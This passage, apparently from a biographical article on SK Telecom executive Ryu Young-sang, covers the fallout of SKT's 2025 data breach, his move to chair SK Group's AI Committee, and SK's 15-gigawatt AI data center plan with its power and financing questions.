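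The ministry announced on 4 July that SKT should waive the fees, and the vice minister warned that the company could eventually lose its license if it refused. President Lee Jae-myung had said the day before that no customer should lose money because of the company's fault, according to Daum's *SKT responds to gov't order with termination fee waiver service*. SKT's board held an emergency meeting within hours and agreed to waive the fees. Ryu said the board had decided after intense discussion that a waiver was in the interests of the company and its shareholders, Asia Economy reports.

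The waiver applied to people who left between 19 April and 14 July, so anyone still undecided had ten days. SKT also offered customers who stayed a package worth 500 billion won, including half-price service in August and 50 gigabytes of extra data a month until the end of the year. The company promised to spend another 700 billion won on security over five years, double its security staff, and have its security chief report directly to the chief executive, according to *SKT unveils W1tr post-hack plan after government probe* (Jo, 2025).

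Far fewer people left than Ryu had feared. SKT had 21.89 million handset subscribers at the end of September, almost 840,000 fewer than at the end of March, according to TelecomTV's *SKT suffers cyberbreach fallout, appoints new CEO*. The waiver was not the main cause of this loss. In April and May alone, 677,491 people left and 157,631 joined, a net loss of about 520,000, according to Daum's *Subscriber exodus continues for SK Telecom after mass data leak*. SKT had also suspended new sign-ups for a time while it replaced cards, which increased the net loss. Ryu's worst case assumed an open-ended waiver with nothing to persuade people to stay, so the result does not prove his estimate wrong, but it suggests that SKT could have afforded to settle the matter in May.

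### The fine and the loss

On 28 August the privacy regulator announced a fine of 134.8 billion won against SKT, the largest it had imposed. The previous record was a combined 100 billion won against Google and Meta in 2022. SKT's fine was exceeded in June 2026, when the online retailer Coupang was fined 423 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026).

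SKT went to court in January 2026, after Ryu had left, to have its fine canceled. It argued that nobody had confirmed any financial damage to customers, and The Korea Times expected it to cite the 1.2 trillion won it had spent on compensation and reform. SKT had probably not spent all of that yet, because the sum equals the whole July program, which includes security investment planned over five years. The company also objected to how the fine was calculated. Total Telecom's *SK Telecom to fight regulator over record data breach fine* reports that the regulator based it on SKT's mobile revenue, whereas in 2023 it fined LG U+ only 6.8 billion won, based on revenue from the hacked system alone.

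The regulator's later treatment of KT weakens both arguments. In July 2026 it fined KT 54 billion won over a separate breach, again basing the fine on 4G and 5G revenue. Criminals had charged about 240 million won to 368 KT customers, yet the regulator rated the case as less serious than SKT's because the leak affected only 16,647 users and included no authentication keys. The regulator thus gave great weight to the scale and sensitivity of a leak, even where customers lost no money.

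The Korea Consumer Agency also rejected the claim that customers had suffered no harm. It recommended that SKT pay each affected customer 100,000 won. *SK Telecom rejects arbitration recommending W100,000 compensation per customer* (Nam, 2026) says this would have cost about 2.3 trillion won in total. SKT refused, so customers who wanted compensation had to sue.

The breach had its greatest effect on SKT's results in the third quarter of 2025, which SK Telecom (2025) published on 30 October.

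| Third quarter of 2025 | SKT with its subsidiaries | SKT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.98 trillion won | 2.66 trillion won |
| Operating result | Profit of 48.4 billion won | Loss of 52.2 billion won |
| Net result | Loss of 166.7 billion won | Loss of 206.6 billion won |

SKT alone made an operating loss of 52.2 billion won, compared with an operating profit of 457 billion won a year earlier. The company attributed the fall mainly to the customer package. The fine did not affect the operating figures, since SKT booked it as a non-operating expense, but it equaled about four fifths of the group's net loss. That net loss, 166.7 billion won including subsidiaries, ended a run of quarterly net profits going back to 2000, according to Bizhankook's *SKT CEO Jung Jae-heon's First Task*. SKT paid no dividend for the quarter, and its share of the mobile market had fallen below 40 percent,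 according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT's Operating Profit Plunges 91%*.

### Jung Jai-hun and the two divisions

SKT announced Ryu's replacement on the same day as these results. The new chief executive, Jung Jai-hun (also spelled Jeong Jae-heon), had been a judge for about twenty years and was the first lawyer to run the company. He had also headed the national courts' computing bureau, which had about 130 court staff and 800 contractors, according to Bizhankook's *What is the fate of the three major telecom CEOs*.

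Jung joined SKT's legal department in 2020 and helped set up SK Square the following year. From 2024 he was SKT's president for external affairs and chief governance officer, and he chaired the SUPEX Council's governance committee. SKT said it expected him to strengthen the organization's "fundamentals and principles" and restore trust. His legal background was also relevant because SKT had the fine to contest and customers were already suing.

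Jung had led SKT's effort to win back customers after the breach. His promotion therefore looks like a decision to continue the response SKT began under Ryu, but with a new leader.

The reorganization also kept to Ryu's plan. SKT split into a telecom company-in-company and the AI one that Ryu had announced in September. Han Myung-jin, chief executive of SK Square, took over the telecom division. On 31 October SKT named its strategy chief Yoo Kyung-sang, formerly of Google, and Jung Seok-geun, who had run an AI division at the internet company Naver, as joint heads of the AI division, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT Appoints Yoo Kyungsang and Jung Seokgeun, Former Google and Naver Executives*. SKT said separate divisions would let it run each business in a way that suited that business and make decisions faster.

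### Why Ryu left

Ryu moved to the SUPEX Council as chairman of its AI Committee. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK Group Executive Appointments*, SK Group announced the move as part of a wider reshuffle that it said would speed up restructuring and bring forward a new generation of leaders. The group came closest to mentioning the breach when it said it had chosen executives who could "solve problems and build customer trust".

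*Deployment of Field-Oriented Leaders" Lee Hyung-hee Promoted to Vice Chairman at SK* (Financial News, 2025) says more directly that Ryu stepped down to take responsibility for the hack, but it quotes neither Ryu nor the group saying so. When Ryu promised in July to "take full responsibility", he was talking about corrective measures, not resigning.

Other journalists connected the move with the breach. Commsrisk's *SK Telecom Loses 840,000 Mobile Users after Data Breach; Changes CEO* describes Ryu as "shifted upstairs" after failing to repair his own reputation, and says that SKT brought forward a change many already expected. Ryu might have been due to move on anyway, since his predecessor, Park Jung-ho, had also run the company for about four years.

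By then, KT's chief executive was under more pressure than Ryu. At a parliamentary hearing on 21 October, lawmakers compared SKT's conduct favorably with that of KT and LG U+, which had hacking cases of their own. One said that SKT had taken 42 hours to respond and KT at least seven days, according to Asia Business Daily's *[2025 Audit] SKT Reassessed, KT and LG Uplus Criticized* (2025). Asked why SKT had reported its breach first, Ryu said he understood it to be a legal obligation. The lawmakers called on KT's chief executive to resign, and he said he did not rule it out.

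Still, the breach is the most likely reason that Ryu lost the job when he did. SKT announced its new leadership about a month earlier than usual, on the day it reported the loss. Chey's group still valued Ryu enough to give him a senior post, but wanting him to concentrate on AI does not fully explain the move, because five weeks earlier he had told employees that he would head the new AI division while remaining chief executive.

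## Head of SK Group's AI Committee, and SK Telecom under a new chief

### What the committee's chair can do

Ryu's new post covers more companies than his old one but gives him less direct power. The AI Committee coordinates AI strategy across SK Group, which includes SK Hynix and several energy and construction companies as well as SKT. The committee belongs to the SUPEX Council, the group's highest consultative body according to *SK그룹, 2027년 사장단 인사...최태원의 ‘안정 속 쇄신’* (전, 2026). At its October 2026 meeting, the council shared appointments that each company's board had already decided.

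Each SK company's chief executive is responsible for managing it. *SK그룹, 부회장 승진 없었다…최창원 체제 후 달라진 인사 공식* (류, 2026), in ZDNet Korea, traces this arrangement to late 2023, when the group also reorganized the council's coordinating role. There is no public sign that the AI Committee's chair can order an SK company to spend money or change a product. Ryu can propose joint projects and speak for the group. Companies may find it hard to ignore a council so close to the chairman, but they still make the formal decisions.

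At SKT, by contrast, Ryu had a budget, a seat on the board and revenue targets that investors could check. The difference shows in the group's largest AI project, a plan SK announced in the summer of 2026 to build 15 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centers. Chey introduced it at a government briefing, Jung presented the details to President Lee Jae-myung, and SKT took charge of design, construction and operation. Ryu's most visible part was explaining the reasoning behind the plan to foreign companies.

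### The case for exporting tokens

He did this on 2 July 2026 in a speech to the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea. The program allotted 15 minutes for the speech (AMCHAM Korea, *AMCHAM AI Forum 2026*, 2026). About 150 people from government, business and universities attended, according to Lee (2026) in *AMCHAM launches AI leadership council in Korea*.

A token is the smallest unit in which a generative AI model takes in and produces text, images or sound. In text, it is usually a word or part of a word. Companies that sell access to models often charge by the token, so Ryu could treat tokens as goods that a country makes and sells.

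*유영상 SK AI 위원장 "반도체 넘어 토큰 수출국 돼야"...AI 3대 강국 승부수* (권, 2026) reports Ryu as saying that exports had fed South Korea for 60 years, and that a country without oil could still produce tokens. South Korea supplies about 80 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. But it has too little infrastructure for producing AI services, so it sells a component and spends the money on the finished product from abroad. If nothing changes, Ryu said, the country will become a token importer.

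His answer was the "AI factory", a data center planned as a single production line, from processors, memory and servers to power, cooling and AI models. Ryu thought the contest between countries would come down to who could produce the most tokens most cheaply. He asked for:

- national AI factories on a gigawatt scale
- Korean foundation models
- efforts to bring the AI factories of global technology companies to South Korea
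- wider use of AI in public services, healthcare, education, manufacturing, finance and defense
- development of domestic industries in power equipment, cooling and next-generation memory

Much of what Ryu supported was already government policy. Three days earlier, the government had announced three "megaprojects" that included large AI data centers across the country. On 24 July, President Lee pledged to make South Korea a global AI production hub (Nguyen, 2026, *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*).

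In 권's account, Ryu's argument includes no figure for what South Korea spends on foreign AI services, so it is unclear how much of the country's chip income goes abroad this way. Buying a service from abroad is also not a loss in itself, because South Korea gains from making its own tokens only if it can do so at a competitive cost, which depends largely on electricity and capital.

Two of his requests, attracting foreign data centers and exporting tokens, also lead to different results. If an American company runs its own models in a Korean data center, that company sells the tokens, while South Korea earns rent, wages, taxes and payments for electricity. To export its own tokens, South Korea would need Korean models or services that foreigners want to buy. Attracting foreign data centers is probably easier, and SK's plan starts there.

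### The 15-gigawatt plan

SK Telecom announced that it would open the first 5 GW of AI data center capacity in stages from 2029. It planned more than 2 GW in the southeast, starting in Ulsan, and 1 GW in the southwest, leaving nearly 2 GW without an announced region. The full 15 GW would follow by 2035, at a pace that depends on demand and financing, according to The Korea Times' *SK Telecom plans 15GW AI data center buildout across Korea by 2035*.

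Electricity is the most obvious difficulty. South Korea's record peak demand is about 104 GW, so 15 GW running at full power would equal about a seventh of it. The Asia Business Daily's *2038 Data Center Power Consumption Projected at 30 TWh* gives the forecasts from an earlier national power plan, which predates the megaprojects. The same newspaper's *Power Demand Surges by 38GW for AI and Semiconductors* reports newer estimates by Park Wooyoung of the Korea Energy Economics Institute. *1,000 Trillion Won and 3 Million GPUs* (Yun, 2026) gives SK's own figure for its first phase.

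| | Electricity per year |
|---|---|
| All South Korean data centers in 2025, earlier national plan | 8.2 TWh |
| All South Korean data centers in 2038, earlier national plan | 30 TWh |
| SK's first 5 GW | 50 TWh |
| New AI data centers of all companies by 2035 (18.4 GW), Park's estimate | 121 TWh |
| South Korea's total generation in 2025 | 596 TWh |

SK's figure looks high, since 5 GW running continuously for a year comes to 44 TWh. SK's figure may include cooling on top of the 5 GW. At the rate of use Park assumes, the first phase would need about 33 TWh, still more than the earlier plan's forecast for all data centers in the country in 2038.

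SK Telecom says nuclear and gas plants keep the country's power supply stable. That may be true of the present system, but the new sites also need power lines, and 30 of the 54 transmission and substation projects in the earlier national plan are likely to be late. The energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, said a data center might take two or three years to prepare and electricity infrastructure much longer.

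Other critics worry that the country will build too much. The government raised its forecast of peak demand in 2040 by about 27 GW in four months, to at least 158 GW. The Korea Times editorial *Korea's AI ambition faces power crunch* (2026) notes that even this forecast counts only part of the demand from AI data centers, because the investment is uncertain. BizHankook's *Inflated by 6 Times Due to 'Rosy' Semiconductor Outlook?* quotes experts as saying that officials took companies' investment plans at face value and prepared no scenario for a downturn. If the data centers never open, the public could pay for idle power plants through higher bills or taxes. SK can slow its spending if customers don't appear, but the state has to commit to plants and power lines years earlier.

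SK Telecom estimates that the plan will cost about 70 trillion won per gigawatt, which comes to 350 trillion won for the first phase and 1,050 trillion won in total. The first phase alone would cost almost 20 times SKT's 2024 revenue, and 70 times the 5 trillion won that SKT planned to invest in AI over five years when Ryu announced the AI division in September 2025. SKT expects most of the difference to come from partners, long-term customer contracts and project loans.

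Most of those others would have to be foreign. Yun (2026) reports in *Global AIDC Competition* that Kang Joong-hyup, chairman of the Korea Data Center Association, said there were almost no cases of services failing for lack of data center space in South Korea. There is stronger evidence of a shortage abroad. SK Telecom cites a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that the United States will be about 15 GW short by 2030, and Yun describes Google rationing its Gemini models to Meta because Google lacked computing power. A shortage in the United States gives American companies a reason to consider South Korea, though it does not guarantee that they will choose it.

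SKT already has one such customer, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The two are building the Ulsan center at an estimated cost of 7 trillion won, and SKT expects to open it in the second half of 2027. Its eventual size is less clear. The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (2026) reports that Chey said in September that capacity under construction had grown to nearly 900 megawatts. According to the headline of 전's *최태원 SK 회장, “울산 AI 데이터센터 협의, 900㎿까지 진척* (2026), talks had reached that figure. 전's version is more plausible because 7 trillion won pays for 100 megawatts at SK's own price, which matches the size Yun gives for the AWS project.

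SK Telecom is also working with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors. Cherney and Yang (2026) report plans for a 2 GW center with Nvidia processors and SK Hynix memory, due online in 2027. In its own statement, SK Telecom promises only that an AI factory will start operating that year and grow to gigawatt scale later.

SK Group stands to profit at nearly every step. The first phase would need 3 million GPUs with 24 million HBM modules, which SK Hynix sells. Other SK companies would supply energy and construction, and SKT would run the sites. SK's 15 GW is also about four fifths of the government's 18.4 GW target for 2035. Ryu's argument could still be right, but SK would be the main beneficiary of several policies he asked for.

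### The K-AI Alliance and the missing applications

By late November Ryu was more guarded about where AI was making money. On 27 November 2026 the AI Committee hosted a meeting in Seoul of the K-AI Alliance, the group of Korean AI companies he had started at SKT. The alliance had grown from 7 members in February 2023 to 54, according to 박 (2026), in *SK, K-AI 얼라이언스 제대로…"100개사·기업가치 100조 목표*. SK now wants 100 members with a combined value of 100 trillion won.

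Ryu built his speech around the "AI flywheel", a cycle in which useful services bring in revenue that pays for further investment. Chey had made the flywheel the group's theme two weeks before the speech, urging every SK company to redefine itself as an AI company (Ko, 2026, *SK chairman calls for AI expansion beyond chips into models, services*). Ryu said the flywheel was turning only in infrastructure, where capital and investment drove it, and had not yet reached applications. He called the next one to two years a crucial turning point.

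This is a problem for the argument he made in July. Data centers can fill up for a while because investors pay for them, but in the long run someone has to earn enough from AI applications to keep buying tokens. Chey had warned in September that a bubble could form if AI investment failed to produce enough returns. SK's first 5 GW will not begin to open until 2029, after the period Ryu called decisive.

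He set the alliance three tasks for 2027: cutting the cost of using AI, creating services that people and factories can't do without, and sharing the gains among members. He argued that global technology companies could compete alone in everything from infrastructure to applications, but Korean companies had to combine their strengths. The alliance also signed an agreement with two venture capital firms to help members find customers and investors abroad.

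Ryu has made no known public statement on AI safety since taking over the committee, and his policy comments have concerned investment and industrial support rather than rules for AI. At the July forum, speakers from the security company Palo Alto Networks and the testing company UL Solutions covered AI risks. Ryu's speech to the chamber in August 2025, while he still ran SKT, also emphasized investment and industrial support. He placed South Korea in a third tier behind the United States and China, and presented SK as a "full-stack provider" of chips, data centers and services (Nam, 2025, *Experts address Korea's potential as AI powerhouse at AMCHAM-Korea Times forum*). In September 2026, however, Chey named safety, along with speed and scale, as central to SK's AI strategy.

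### SK Telecom under Jung

Jung took over a company still paying for the breach. Bizhankook reported brokers' estimates that SKT and its subsidiaries made an operating profit of about 84 billion won in the fourth quarter of 2025, two thirds less than a year earlier but more than in the third quarter. The customer package and a voluntary retirement program at SK Broadband reduced profit. By early 2026 SKT was winning back market share, partly because KT was letting customers leave without a fee after a breach of its own.

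SKT's main performance measure had been EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, which leaves out the cost of equipment wearing out. Jung replaced it with return on invested capital, which compares profit with the money put into the business. This is a stricter test for a company about to build data centers, and it gives SKT another reason to use partners' money.

SK Group kept the heads of its main companies in its appointments of 30 October 2026. The announcement included no change at SKT, so Jung evidently stayed. Park Ju-geun, head of the research firm Leaders Index, said the small number of promotions probably reflected weak results at SK companies other than Hynix, though he did not single out SKT.

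On 3 December SKT abandoned the separate mobile and AI divisions it had adopted when Ryu left. It had expected them to make decisions faster. 류 (2026), in *최태원의 'AI 플라이휠' 속도…반도체 넘어 에너지에도 힘 싣는 SK*, reports that SKT ended the separation after one year to connect the two businesses more closely. Han Myung-jin, who had run the mobile division, became head of all business operations. SKT also created an AI data center division under Jung Seok-geun, who still runs SK Hyper, the SK company that shares the data center business with SKT. 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK그룹, 4년 만에 세 자릿수 임원 인사…리밸런싱 넘어 '성장 모드'*, describe the change as removing a wall between mobile and AI.

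The single AI division that Ryu had planned to head is gone, but most of what he wanted SKT to sell remains. SKT's strategy now focuses on data centers, the bottom layer of his AI Pyramid, on a far larger scale than the 100-megawatt site he described in March 2025. SKT also kept developing its own language model. Its A.X K1 has more than 500 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and SKT's team came first in the second round of the government's foundation model contest, according to MoneyToday's *SKT AI CIC Head Yoo Kyung-sang* (2026). Yoo, then head of the AI division, said SKT aimed to be the first company in Asia to export "full-stack AI" by 2030, which is close to Ryu's goal.

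SKT also kept the assistant A., and in early 2026 it was planning to charge for it through subscriptions or phone plans. Bizhankook says A. had passed 10 million monthly users by September 2025, but that month Ryu gave 10 million as the number of subscribers, a looser measure. SKT had not yet shown that people would pay for A., the question Ryu could not answer in 2023.

Ryu was still chairman of the AI Committee in December 2026. 박 gives him that title at the alliance meeting on 27 November. *SK, 신규 임원 112명 선임…SK하이닉스 AI 연구센터 신설* (권, 2026) reports that the announcement of 3 December included a new head for the SUPEX Council's social value committee but no change at the AI Committee. Ryu shares some of the coordinating work with Kwon Young-su, a strategy executive at SK Innovation whom the group promoted in October to a president's post at the council. Kwon is responsible for cooperation between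 SK companies and for future growth businesses.
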